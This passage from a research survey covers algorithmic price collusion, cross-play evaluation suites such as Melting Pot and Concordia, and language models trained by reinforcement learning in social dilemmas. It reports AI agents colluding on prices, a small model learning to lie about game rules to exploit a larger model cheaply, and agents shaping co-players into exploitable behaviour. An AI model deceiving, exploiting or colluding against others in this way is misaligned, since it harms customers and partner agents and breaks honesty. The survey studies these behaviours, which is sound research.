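A firm could also plan a longer deviation, such as undercutting for several rounds or choosing its prices during the price war so that the rival raises its own price sooner. Once the rival's policy is frozen, the rival is a fixed environment with 225 states, so dynamic programming can find the best policy against it. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso calculated each firm's best-response gain, which is how much it could increase its profit by switching to that policy. The average gain was 17.5%. Only 124 of the 2,048 firms were playing a best response, and both firms were doing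 so in only one pair.

If a rival charged 1.78 regardless of what a firm did, the firm would earn only about 10% more by undercutting it in every round than by matching its price. The larger average gain suggests that the best deviations often lead the rival to charge more than it normally would, although unequal prices within pairs may explain part of the difference.

This result seems to contradict Calvano and colleagues, who reported that in about half of their main runs, each firm was playing a best response to the other at the prices they normally charged. Firms lost only 0.2% of profit on average by not playing a best response, which left even a clever opponent little to exploit. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso believe that this calculation considered only one price change at a time, after which the firm returned to its learned policy. A longer plan can be profitable even if every single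 change is unprofitable.

The 2020 paper's description supports their reading, because it refers to solving a system of linear equations, and the equations would be nonlinear if the firm could choose its best price in every later round.

Differences in training explain some of the gap. The 1,024 pairs trained for two million rounds, with the prices reset every 10,000 rounds. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained five more pairs under the original stopping rule and without resets, the average best-response gain fell to 10.4%. Five pairs are a small sample, but 10.4% is still far larger than 0.2%.

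The price war therefore deters a simple undercut but not a well-planned deviation, so the high prices depend on neither firm trying one. The firms miss these profitable deviations because they have almost stopped exploring by the time their prices settle. Their estimates for unusual prices come from a few early trials or from the starting values.

### A strategy or a convention of the pair

An agent can use a strategy with a new partner, but a convention works only among agents that share it. To test which one the firms had learned, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso randomly paired firms from different training runs, with their learning turned off. In 2,000 such pairings, the collusion index fell from 0.669 to 0.134.

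Differences in the prices the firms had learned do not seem to fully explain the low index. When the researchers matched firms from pairs that had settled on the same price, the index was still only 0.138. Two such firms could hold the shared price if they started there, but the test averages over all 225 starting points, and from most of them the firms could not return to that price together.

An earlier study by Eschenbaum and colleagues, which used 20 prices, also found that collusion broke down after re-pairing. They attributed this to overfitting, meaning each policy had become too specific to its training partner. Collusion survived the change of partner when each firm could see only its own last price, so whether collusion transfers depends on what the firms observe.

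If the firms keep learning, re-pairing may interrupt collusion only temporarily. When Calvano and colleagues re-paired their trained firms and let them continue to learn, the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20% and then rose again. The firms settled into new policies in less than a tenth of the original training time, although with somewhat lower profits. That still took tens of thousands of rounds, which would last more than a year at one price change an hour.

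Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also tested each firm against a scripted grim-trigger player that began at a high price. Within four rounds, 77% of the firms undercut it and permanently lost its cooperation.

This shows that most of the firms had not learned a general policy of cooperating with a willing partner. It is weaker evidence about whether they would punish a partner, because a frozen policy responds only to the last pair of prices and can't recognise grim trigger. An unfamiliar pair of prices may have set off the firm's own price war.

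Lopes de Moraes and De Losso showed that one round of memory is enough for a firm to punish a rival. They wrote two punishment policies by hand into tables of the same size as the learning firms' tables. One policy charged the competitive price until the rival stopped undercutting, and the other charged it permanently after the first undercut. Both worked as intended, so limited memory does not explain why Q-learning did not find them.

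The best-response gain is stronger evidence against deterrence than the re-pairing result, because it was positive even against the partner each firm had trained with. Re-pairing doesn't test deterrence directly, since two firms could enforce a private arrangement with real threats and still fail to coordinate with strangers.

### The case for genuine collusion

Calvano and his co-authors defended their interpretation in a 2023 article. According to Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, Calvano's team distinguishes genuine collusion from the spurious high prices that result when a programmer sets the initial estimates too high. The team considers its main result genuine collusion because firms respond to undercutting with a price war and prices depend on how patient the firms are.

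Their 2020 experiments offer other evidence for this view. After a small forced cut, both firms lowered their prices further in the next round. If prices were merely drifting back to their usual level, there would be no obvious reason for them to move away from it first. Profit gains were also higher where the rival's response was harsher, with a correlation of 0.76 across learning and exploration settings.

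In theory, Q-learning firms can also learn genuine punishment. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) gives sufficient conditions for them to return to the competitive price after a deviation and then raise their prices step by step. This result shows that such policies can arise, but not that a particular pair of trained firms has learned them.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso acknowledge that their conclusions apply only to tabular Q-learners, one model of demand, 15 prices and γ = 0.95. Their best-response test is also demanding, because no real competitor could compute an exact best reply to a rival's hidden policy. Against a competitor that tries only occasional price cuts, the price war may be enough to keep prices high. The evidence supports retaliation of this limited kind, but not the stronger claim that neither firm could profit by changing its policy.

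This distinction matters for remedies. Sivachandran and Paleja (2026), in *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games*, assume that punishment sustains the high prices. During training, they reduce an agent's reward when it behaves differently after a rival's defection than after cooperation. They report that this greatly reduces collusion in both tabular agents and deep Q-networks.

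Their success does not confirm the punishment explanation, because the method also pushes the agents' estimates towards the competitive equilibrium. The penalty also does not distinguish punishment from other reactions to a change in the rival's price, including reactions that leave deviation profitable.

### How prices can stay high without punishment

Firms can keep prices high because their learning errors are correlated. The economists Banchio and Mantegazza call this spontaneous coupling. The firms mostly try low prices in the same rounds, so neither learns how much it would earn by undercutting alone. A similar process kept memoryless Q-learners cooperating in the donation game.

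Asker and colleagues gave short-sighted agents an estimate of what the prices they had not chosen would have earned in the same round, and prices fell to the competitive level. With these estimates, an agent doesn't have to try undercutting to learn that it would have earned more.

These explanations don't fully account for the 2020 results, because firms without memory gained little in that experiment. Memory seems to help the firms sustain high prices, even if they don't use it to make every deviation unprofitable.

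Firms can also overprice because they estimate demand incorrectly. Baek, Farias and Wu (2026), in *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices*, study firms that fit a straight line to their own past prices and sales and ignore their rivals' prices. Suppose a firm's true sales are

6 − 2 × own price + rival's price

and production costs nothing. The competitive price is then 2 and the monopoly price is 3. If the rival's price is unrelated to the firm's own, the firm correctly finds that raising its price by 1 loses 2 sales. If the two prices always rise and fall together by the same amount, each increase of 1 appears to lose only 1 sale, because the rival's increase sends customers back. The firm then estimates its sales as 6 minus its own price and charges 3, the monopoly price.

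In general, with b as the true effect of the firm's own price and c as the effect of the rival's,

fitted slope = −b + c × Cov(own price, rival's price) / Var(own price)

so a positive correlation makes customers look less sensitive to price than they are. The firms need not copy each other to produce this correlation. Baek and colleagues prove that it can arise after a period of independent random pricing, if the firms start at similar prices on the same side of the competitive price. Their estimates then move both prices in the same direction, and the correlation persists. Prices also rose above the competitive level in simulations based on Boston's rental market.

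Wu and Zeevi (2026), in *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*, find that this outcome is fragile. If sellers who ignore their rivals keep varying their prices at random, and the variation does not fade, prices converge to the competitive level. In a mixed market, sellers who include rivals' prices in their demand model earn more than those who leave them out. Each seller therefore has an incentive to include them, and when all sellers do, prices become competitive.

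In *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration*, Carissimo, Falniowski and colleagues (2025) modeled two designers who each choose a learning rate, an exploration rate and a discount factor for a Q-learning firm, and simulated all one million combinations of settings. When each designer chose the best reply to the other's settings, prices ended only slightly above the competitive level. Highly collusive prices required settings that the designers would have to choose jointly.

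Their market was more competitive than the one in the 2020 study, because the firm with the lower price took every customer, and they counted profits earned during learning. The result still raises doubts about experiments that give both firms the same settings without testing whether competing designers would choose them. A joint choice of settings is more plausible when one platform or vendor supplies both firms' software.

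### Deep learning and language models

Firms use learning algorithms to set prices. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) cites a finding that 27% of companies selling repricing software describe their algorithms as self-learning. But simulated Q-learners learn very slowly. At one price change an hour, the typical rate for German petrol stations in one field study, a million rounds would take 114 years.

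In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, Frick (2026) shortened this to about 50,000 rounds, or just under six years at the same pace. He used soft actor-critic, a deep reinforcement learning method that trains one neural network to estimate the value of prices and another to choose them. These networks can apply what they learn about one price to similar prices, whereas a table stores each value separately.

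In 36% of the tests, the rival's response made a one-round deviation unprofitable. In the rest, the deviating firm typically gained only hundredths of a percent. Frick interprets the unprofitable cases as high prices sustained by rewards and punishments. But most Q-learning pairs also passed a one-round test, even though a longer deviation could still bring large gains. An approximate search for the best response to Frick's frozen networks would be more informative than a one-round test. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso leave open whether deep learning agents acquire real punishment strategies.

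Language models can reach high prices without any training in the market. In 2024 Fish and colleagues told agents running on GPT-4, a model now several generations old, to maximise long-run profit and gave them a record of past rounds. The agents soon charged more than the competitive price, though how much more depended on seemingly minor wording in the prompt. In their written plans, they expressed concern about starting a price war. This is weak evidence that the concern caused the high prices, because a model's stated reasons may not reflect how it chose its price.

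Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, tested newer models in a market with four firms, where the competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05. Each agent saw the last 20 rounds and its own latest short notes, but could not communicate with the others. Each combination of models played 20 runs of 200 rounds. Lee used the cheapest model from each of four providers and set its reasoning to the minimum, so the results may not apply to stronger models.

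| Model running all four firms | Share of the extra monopoly profit |
|---|---|
| Claude | 79% |
| Gemini | 72% |
| DeepSeek | 24% |
| GPT | none |

The GPT firms earned low profits because their prices never settled and drifted above the monopoly level, where many customers stopped buying. Low profits are therefore not proof of competition, and can occur at prices that are worse for customers than those under successful collusion.

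Mixing models did not reliably reduce collusion. Markets with Gemini were more collusive than expected from the single-model markets, because Gemini opened at the highest price. Markets with Claude were less collusive than expected, because Claude lowered its price when its rivals did. Two GPT firms were enough to keep prices from settling in any market.

In mixed markets, DeepSeek firms earned the most, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT. Gemini kept prices high, but its partners charged slightly less and won more of the customers. Once prices had settled, Gemini responded to a new undercut by lowering its own price only about one time in five. Lee compares this to price leadership, in which one firm sets a high price and its competitors profit by staying just below it.

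Prices in these markets stayed high even though the leading firm seldom retaliated, so a regulator looking only for retaliation could miss the problem. Telling agents not to collude may not prevent it. Lee describes a 2026 experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in which such an instruction did not reduce collusion among language-model agents, but an external enforcement mechanism did.

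## Tests with partners the agents have never met

A high joint payoff between two agents that trained together doesn't show how either would act with a new partner. For example, the pricing agents whose prices fell after re-pairing had learned something close to a private convention. Researchers have to test an agent with different partners to learn about its own policy.

### Swapping partners between training runs

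Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a simple test of this kind, which they call joint policy correlation. They trained the same pair of agents several times, changing only the random seed. They then let the first player from each run play with the second player from every run. If D is the average joint reward of pairs that trained together and O is the average for pairs that did not, the proportional loss from swapping partners is

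(D − O) / D

Their main example is Laser Tag, in which an agent earns a reward of 1 each time it hits the other twice with a beam, and the other reappears elsewhere. Agents lose nothing when hit, so the joint reward is the number of successful tags. They also tested a version of Gathering without the beam, and Pathfind, in which both agents earn 1 when both have reached their destinations.

| Game | Trained together | Trained separately | Loss | Loss with varied training partners |
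|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laser Tag, smallest map | 30.44 | 20.03 | 34.2% | 5.5% |
| Laser Tag, largest map | 20.15 | 5.71 | 71.7% | 15.0% |
| Gathering without the beam | 147.34 | 146.89 | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Pathfind | 108.73 | 106.32 | 2.2% | none |

The separately trained agents had used the same algorithm on the same map. In Laser Tag they still lost a third of their reward on the smallest map, and more on larger maps, where each agent saw less of the game. Swapping partners made little difference in the other two games, presumably because those games require little coordination.

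The last column shows the effect of a different training method. Lanctot and colleagues started with random play and trained a series of policies, each against a mixture of the earlier ones. This greatly reduced the loss in Laser Tag, but on the smallest map, agents that had trained together collected slightly less than before, 28.20 instead of 30.44.

A small drop in score with new partners is not evidence of cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma, agents that always defect lose nothing when researchers swap their partners, and neither do agents that always cooperate, although any defector could exploit them. The test may not reveal this weakness because the new partners all come from the same training procedure and may not include a defector.

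### The Melting Pot protocol

*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduces a suite that tests agents with strangers designed to behave in different ways. Its example is a company that makes self-driving cars. The company doesn't know whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or most of the traffic, and the cars will have to deal with drivers they never met in training.

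Each test, or scenario, combines a substrate with a background population. The substrate is the game's map, objects and rules. The background population is a group of agents, called bots, that the designers reserve for testing. Developers may train their own agents in the substrate for as long as they like and by any method, but never with the bots. These agents, called the focal population, then enter the scenario with frozen policies. Their score is the average reward per focal agent, excluding the bots' rewards.

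Focal agents are the majority in resident mode and the minority in visitor mode, with bots filling the other places. In a third mode, every player is a copy of one focal policy. In a game about chemical reactions, agents trained with an algorithm called OPRE did badly in this mode but well in the other scenarios, because some of them had learned specialised roles that relied on others to do the rest of the work.

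Rewards differ widely between games, so the designers rescale them:

score = (agent's reward − lowest reward) / (highest reward − lowest reward)

The lowest reward in the comparison usually comes from an agent that moves at random, and the highest usually comes from an exploiter, an agent trained directly in the scenario with its bots.

This scale can mislead. In the suite's version of the Coin Game, a random agent gets a large negative reward and agents that defect get about zero. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the random agent gets −100 and the best agent gets 2. An agent that gets 0 then scores 0.98, even though mutual cooperation would have brought 60. In *Melting Pot 2.0*, Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2022) expanded the suite to more than 250 scenarios in over 50 substrates. They warn that every algorithm they tested looked good in the Coin Game although none had learned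 to cooperate.

### One game, several kinds of stranger

The table gives five of the scenarios that Agapiou and colleagues describe for Clean Up, a seven-player game with the same dilemma as CleanUp-Lite. Players get a reward of 1 for each apple they collect, and apples grow more slowly as the river gets dirtier. Players get no reward for cleaning the river, and they have to leave the orchard to do it.

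| Focal agents | Bots | What the bots do | What works for the focal agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | Clean, whatever the others do | Eat and leave the cleaning to the bots |
| 4 | 3 | Eat and never clean | Clean at the same time, so that apples grow faster than the bots can eat them |
| 3 | 4 | Alternate between 200 steps of cleaning and 200 of eating | Clean while the bots eat |
| 6 | 1 | Cleans when at least two others are cleaning | Keep two agents cleaning so that the bot joins in |
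| 5 | 2 | Clean when at least three others are cleaning | Get three agents to clean so that the bots join in |

An agent that never cleans does very well in the first scenario. In the second, four such agents let the river fill up, and soon nobody has anything to eat. An agent that always cleans does badly in both, since it leaves the apples to the bots. To do well in both scenarios, an agent has to observe the others and respond to what they do.

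A high score in the first scenario is therefore no evidence that an agent would ever contribute. Agapiou and colleagues think that eating is the right behaviour there, even for the group as a whole, because the bots rarely eat and extra cleaning would be wasted.

The exploiters did no better than random agents in the second scenario. Each maximised only its own reward, so presumably none learned to clean. Their poor result lowers the top of the scale and inflates the other agents' scores in a scenario where cooperation is essential.

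### Whether group reward helps with strangers

Both editions of Melting Pot tested three learning algorithms, each trained for a billion steps. In 2021 V-MPO had the highest average score, followed by OPRE and A3C. In 2022 a modified and renamed A3C came first. Agapiou and colleagues think the main reason is an added component that rescales rewards during learning, which V-MPO already had in 2021. The ranking probably reflects this kind of engineering more than differences in the ability to cooperate.

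Comparing selfish and prosocial versions of each algorithm is more informative. Selfish agents maximise their own reward, and prosocial agents maximise the group's average reward. In both editions, the prosocial agents scored lower with strangers, on average, than the selfish ones.

Some prosocial agents were easy for defectors to exploit because, as Leibo and colleagues explain, they had learned only to cooperate. In the 2021 stag hunt, and in a game where players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes, prosocial agents trained with A3C and OPRE did about as well as selfish agents when each played with its training partners. When they played with strangers, the prosocial agents' scores fell much closer to those of a random agent.

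In Clean Up, however, only the prosocial agents did significantly better than random in both editions. A selfish learner gets no reward for cleaning, and much of the benefit goes to others, so it has little reason to keep cleaning. By 2022 the prosocial agents were also the best in the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and two versions of Commons Harvest. The stag hunt result had reversed since 2021. The cause of the reversal is unclear, because the scenarios and the training set-up had both changed. But shared reward evidently doesn't always make agents fail with strangers.

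Even when no partner exploits them, prosocial agents have trouble learning which of their own actions helped, because each is rewarded for the others' work, and some learn to do very little.

The main score also leaves out a benefit of prosocial training. In the 2021 tests, the bots earned more on average with prosocial agents than with selfish ones, but an agent that gives up one apple so that the bots gain five lowers its own score. Leibo and colleagues propose the bots' rewards as a secondary measure, partly because harm to bots may indicate how the agents would affect people.

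### What won the Melting Pot contest

*Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) reports on a competition held in 2023. Teams submitted agents for four games: Clean Up, an eight-player prisoner's dilemma, a sixteen-player game about growing berries, and a nine-player game about territory. They could practise on 22 public scenarios and inspect the bots in them. Twenty-three teams reached the final evaluation on 51 held-out scenarios, and eight of those teams outscored the best 2022 baseline.

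During a ten-day practice phase before the final, teams saw their scores on 12 of the 51 held-out scenarios. They could adjust their agents in response, but they couldn't inspect the bots.

The eight successful entries included agents trained with modified rewards, agents that combined imitation with reinforcement learning, and programs with hand-written rules. According to *Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), the winner used a hard-coded policy tailored to the particular games. Hand-written rules can be cooperative, as tit-for-tat is, but this win is not evidence that reinforcement learning produces general cooperation.

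Tešić and colleagues also examined whether the high scorers were good at cooperating. They fitted a statistical model to estimate each entry's abilities from its scores and labels for the kinds of cooperation each scenario demands. The top entries were more likely than others to score well in scenarios labelled as requiring no cooperation, and some lower-ranked entries had stronger cooperative abilities. The researchers suggest that some teams may have concentrated on scenarios where cooperation brought little advantage.

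The top entries may also just have been better at collecting apples and berries, which helps everywhere. The analysis depends on the quality of its labels, which Tešić and colleagues say should be more complete and overlap less. Still, the contest score clearly reflects other skills as well as cooperation.

The ranking rule contributed to this. Trivedi and colleagues define cooperative intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals in ways that also promote social welfare, but they ranked entries by the focal agents' rewards alone. They chose scenarios in which an agent could benefit both itself and the group, but an entry could still gain points without benefiting the bots.

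### The Concordia contest for language-model agents

*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 contest that applied the same design to language models. In these text-based games, an agent reads a description of its situation and writes what it wants to do, and a game master decides what happens. The five settings were friends choosing a pub, merchants haggling over fruit, workers deciding whether to strike, villages negotiating an alliance against raiders, and contestants on a reality show playing small games such as the prisoner's dilemma.

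The contest had 197 participants, and 25 teams submitted final agents. Every agent ran on the same model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters. The teams wrote only the code around it, which handled tasks such as memory, prompts and calculation. The contest therefore tested hand-designed agents rather than policies learned in the games. Gemma 2 was a small model even in 2024, so the results are weak evidence of what current models can do.

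The final evaluation used 14 held-out scenarios. The average score was 0.426, where 0 is the lowest possible result in a scenario and 1 is the highest. Averages varied widely between scenarios, and one was nearly 0.9. Only five entries clearly outperformed the organisers' baseline agent. Scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios that called for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour.

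Smith and colleagues conclude that few agents generalised across the different settings. Several participants reported much higher scores in the development phase, which suggests they had fitted their agents to the public scenarios. The model also sometimes produced irrelevant text, so some failures were unrelated to cooperation.

In resident mode, most players are copies of the same entry, and two teams designed their agents to take advantage of this. One agent tried to detect its own clones and cooperate with them, and the other changed its strategy depending on whether it found likely colluders. They ranked 20th and 23rd of 26, counting the baseline.

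The organisers ranked entries by Elo rating, a system from chess that estimates strength from pairwise wins and losses. They then had the five highest-rated entries and the baseline play one another. By Elo, the entry that had ranked first came last, below the baseline, and the entry that had ranked fourth won. Three other ranking methods put the former leader fourth but agreed with Elo on the winner.

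This reversal is less surprising given how close the original ratings were. First and fourth place were 24 points apart, which on the usual Elo scale gives the leader about a 53% chance of winning a comparison with fourth place. The former leader chose among several personalities to counter its opponents, while the new winner looked for common ground but still pursued its own profit. The second approach may work better with strangers, but a tournament among six agents is too small to show that.

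### Strangers that the designers chose

All these tests depend on who supplies the strangers. To make a Melting Pot bot, the designers typically reward an agent for a chosen event, such as cleaning the river. For more complex behaviour, they train several such skills and combine them with a short script, such as one that makes the bot clean only while others are cleaning. They then check the bots in 10 to 30 episodes and reject those that don't behave as intended. This makes the scenarios easy to interpret, but it limits the strangers to behaviour the designers thought of and could specify.

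The bots also aren't trained to exploit the specific focal agents in a test. Weis and colleagues did train a new exploiter against agents whose policies were frozen, and found that agents adapting in context could be extorted. An agent could pass every Melting Pot scenario and still have a weakness of this kind. Searching for the best response to the focal agents, as researchers did with pricing agents, would test for it directly.

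The final round of the Concordia contest partly addresses the first problem, because the strangers came from rival teams. But they all ran on one language model and may have shared its tendencies. Melting Pot also lets agents learn the physical game thoroughly beforehand, whereas an agent in real use may face an unfamiliar partner and situation at the same time. Leibo and colleagues say that the strangers an agent must deal with may well be human, but every partner in these tests was a program.

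## Language models trained by reinforcement learning in social dilemmas

Unlike earlier agents such as Q-learners, which started these games with no experience, a language model has already learned from human writing, and its developer has usually trained it further to be helpful. Many models therefore cooperate in a social dilemma before being trained on it, but they may stop once reinforcement learning rewards them for their own payoffs.

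Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*. They trained models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, which are small by current standards, on three two-player games of ten rounds each.

### From the prisoner's dilemma to Trust-and-Split

The simplest game was the iterated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Language models' training data probably includes descriptions of this game, so the researchers left out its name and called the two moves A and B.

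In Split No-Comm, the players divide hats, books and balls, ten of each. Each kind of item is worth either 1 or 10 apiece to a player, and both players can see both sets of values. They can't talk. Each player requests a number of items of each kind, and the following rule divides q items:

items received = q × own request / max(q, sum of both requests)

If both players request all ten hats, each gets five, even if hats are worth 10 to one player and 1 to the other. Both would earn more on average by leaving each kind of item to whoever values it more.

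In Trust-and-Split, the players can talk but don't initially know what the coins are worth to them. Each round has ten coins, and each player privately receives a hand of rock, paper or scissors. A coin is worth 10 to the player with the winning hand and 1 to the other. Each player sends one message, and then both request coins at the same time.

Suppose Alice holds rock and Bob holds scissors. They message each other their hands, so both know that the coins are worth more to Alice. If they cooperate, Alice requests ten coins and Bob requests none. She earns 100 and he earns nothing, but he can expect the same treatment when his hand wins, so each averages 50 over many rounds. If Bob also requests ten coins, each player gets five, worth 50 to Alice and 5 to Bob. Both players then see each other's hand and request, so Alice can respond to Bob's greed in the next round.

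The table gives average payoffs per round. The Trust-and-Split payoffs follow from the division rule if messages are honest. The payoff for mutual cooperation in Split No-Comm also follows from the division rule.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy against a cooperator | 5 | 141.7 | 52.5 |
| Both cooperate | 3 | 127.5 | 50 |
| Both greedy | 1 | 82.5 | 27.5 |
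| Cooperator against a greedy player | 0 | 68.3 | 25 |

All three games are social dilemmas, but they differ in how much a player gains by exploiting a cooperator. In Trust-and-Split, a greedy player gains only 2.5 a round against an honest cooperator, while mutual greed lowers each player's payoff by 22.5. One round of punishment would therefore outweigh the gain from one greedy request for any discount factor above 2.5/22.5, or about 0.11. In the prisoner's dilemma with these payoffs, a single round of punishment is never enough. Reciprocity should be easier to sustain in Trust-and-Split, provided the players can learn to communicate.

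### Independent learning leads to greedy play

Piche and colleagues first used independent learning, with each model playing against itself and maximising its own payoff. Their algorithm was a version of GRPO, a policy-gradient method common in language-model training. It runs several games with the same random seed, so the values or hands are identical in each. It then makes an agent's moves at a given point in one game more likely if the agent earned more from that point on than it averaged in the other games, and less likely if it earned less.

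Models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families ended up playing greedily in all three games. In the prisoner's dilemma, every model started above the payoff for mutual defection and drifted down to it, so training removed cooperation that was there at the start. It is less clear whether this happened in the other two games. The Qwen models briefly rose above the greedy payoff before falling back, but the Llama and Gemma models started with low scores and moved directly to greedy play.

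In Split No-Comm, the agents learned to request as much as possible of every item, including items worth little to them. In Trust-and-Split, they reported their hands honestly but still requested all the coins. Lying would have gained them nothing, because the co-player was going to request everything regardless of what they told it.

The researchers also trained agents with the same algorithm on the sum of both players' payoffs. In Trust-and-Split, these agents averaged 49.9 each, almost the maximum, while greedy pairs averaged 27.5. The model was therefore capable of playing the game well, but the selfish reward led it to a different policy.

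But the agents trained on summed reward were easy to exploit. They averaged 17.5 against greedy agents, which averaged 50.6. A cooperator that requested every coin whenever its hand won would have averaged 25, so honesty alone can't explain their low score. When the coins were worth 10 to them, they could have received at most 3.5 of the ten coins on average. They evidently conceded coins even when they held the winning hand. Their training had not discouraged this, because their partners had always shared the same goal.

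### A small model learns to exploit a larger one

An agent with a selfish reward can also learn to exploit a language model that nobody has trained on the game. Piche and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters against a frozen copy of GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model with 120 billion parameters. On average across three training runs of Trust-and-Split, the small model did poorly at first but began to take a growing share of the payoff after about 50 training steps.

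The small model's strategy included lying about the rules. When it held scissors and GPT-OSS-120B held rock, it sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore get the coins. GPT-OSS-120B accepted this. In one published example, GPT-OSS-120B did arithmetic in its written reasoning and didn't consider whether its partner might be deceiving it.

When a lie of this kind succeeds, the victim loses much more than the liar gains. If both players request ten coins, the player with the losing hand earns 5 and the player with the winning hand earns 50. If the lie persuades the player with the winning hand to request nothing, the liar earns 10 and the victim earns 0. An agent rewarded only for its own payoff has no reason to weigh the victim's loss of 50 against its own gain of 5.

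The same training worked against GPT-5 nano, a small commercial model, though the researchers ran it only once. The run took about 56 hours on one graphics processor and about $300 in access fees for GPT-5 nano, so this kind of exploitation is cheap to develop.

Both target models ran at low reasoning effort, and more capable models might detect a false claim about rock, paper and scissors. But more generally, an agent that can practise against a fixed model thousands of times has a chance to find the model's weaknesses, even if the agent is much smaller. The experiment also shows that honest messages between greedy agents were not evidence that the agents were honest, because the same kind of training produced lies when the co-player would act on them.

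### Reciprocity through Advantage Alignment

To get cooperation that is harder to exploit, Piche and colleagues adapted Advantage Alignment, the shaping method that rewards an agent for helping a co-player that has treated it well. For language models, they estimated advantages by comparing games with the same random seed, as in GRPO, and had the agent play an earlier version of itself in half of the games.

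The resulting agents cooperated with one another and acted greedily toward greedy opponents. In the prisoner's dilemma, they cooperated with opponents that always cooperated, and lost only the opening round to opponents that always defected. The next table compares average payoffs in Trust-and-Split. "Summed reward" means an agent trained on the sum of both players' payoffs.

| Agent | Co-player | Agent's average | Co-player's average |
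|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Summed reward | Summed reward | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Summed reward | Greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Summed reward | 44.9 | 37.1 |
| Advantage Alignment | Greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |

Advantage Alignment agents lost little to greedy agents, but they also exploited partners that never punished them. They did the same in Split No-Comm, where they averaged 134 and their unconditionally cooperative partners averaged 102.7. Their cooperation depends largely on the co-player's ability to retaliate, as one would expect from a method that still pursues the agent's own payoff.

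The researchers then trained a new independent learner against the frozen Advantage Alignment agents. It learned to cooperate because it could not find a policy that earned more reward. This approximates the best-response test that the pricing agents failed, and the result is good evidence of robustness, but not proof.

The average of 41.6 for Trust-and-Split includes two of eight training runs in which the agents ended at the payoff for mutual greed, so the other six must have averaged about 46. Two of the eight Split No-Comm runs also failed. In the failed runs, the probabilities used in training drifted away from those used to generate text. The agents' language then degraded, and they often broke the required format. Unstable training may therefore have contributed to these failures as much as the game's incentives did.

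The method did not work on another model family either. When Piche and colleagues applied the same settings to Olmo 3, another model with 7 billion parameters, its output became malformed after about 400 steps in all three runs. They had not tuned the settings for Olmo, so better settings might fix this.

To see which parts of the method mattered, they removed one part at a time and repeated the training with three random seeds. The table gives the average reward when the trained agents play each other.

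| Version | Prisoner's dilemma | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 2.96 | 111.4 | 41.3 |
| No earlier versions as partners | 2.84 | 82.7 | 42.1 |
| No comparison of games with the same seed | 2.96 | 108.3 | 27.0 |
| No shaping term | 1.0 | 83.5 | 29.0 |

Without the shaping term, all runs became greedy, even though the agents still played earlier versions of themselves. This shows that some variety among partners is not enough to produce cooperation. Weis and colleagues suggested that varied partners might be enough to make language models cooperate. The result doesn't refute them, because the random policies they used are a much more varied set of partners than earlier versions of one agent.

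The shaping term also needs careful weighting. Agents become greedy if the weight is too low, but if it is too high, they can increase the term by doing badly themselves. This is because the term multiplies the agent's recent advantages by the co-player's current advantage, so it is positive when both are negative.

A simpler approach is to tell a model to reciprocate. The researchers instructed an untrained Qwen model to play tit-for-tat. It did so in the prisoner's dilemma, but the instructions did not produce robust cooperation in the other two games.

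Advantage Alignment still needs the co-player's rewards during training, although the finished agent does not. A developer who simulates both sides has these rewards, but a company whose agent negotiates with a competitor's agent would have to train against simulated competitors and hope that their rewards resemble the real ones.

Piche and colleagues measured behaviour only within their games, so their results do not show whether an agent that learns to be greedy or deceptive with its co-player would also behave differently in unrelated tasks.

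### Shaping and moral rewards

Language models can learn to steer another model's training. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) introduced ShapeLLM, which adapts the M-FOS and SHAPER methods to language models. Its experiments used the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, which chose each move by producing a single word or letter.

The co-player was an independent learner that updated its weights after every 20-round game. The shaper updated its weights only after five games, using its total reward. The shaper's prompt gave the last pair of moves and a running count of how often each outcome had occurred, which allowed it to detect changes in the co-player's behaviour.

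Two independent learners defected permanently in the prisoner's dilemma and averaged a payoff of 1 per round, matching the result for larger models. Garcia Segura and colleagues report that the shaper led its co-player into exploitable behaviour in the prisoner's dilemma, the heads-or-tails game and chicken (another name for hawk-dove). In a stag hunt and a more cooperative version of the prisoner's dilemma, shaping improved the joint outcome. With earlier shaping agents, too, shaping led to exploitation or cooperation depending on the game.

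*MoralReason* (2025) describes 2024 work by Tennant and colleagues, who trained language-model agents in games with rewards derived from moral theories. A utilitarian reward counts both players' payoffs, while a deontological reward depends on whether the agent follows a rule, such as not defecting against a cooperator.

The trained model also applied its moral framework in other games, but *MoralReason* argues that this is limited evidence of generalisation because those games were so similar to the training games. For the same reason, greed in a second matrix game would not show that an agent had become selfish in general.

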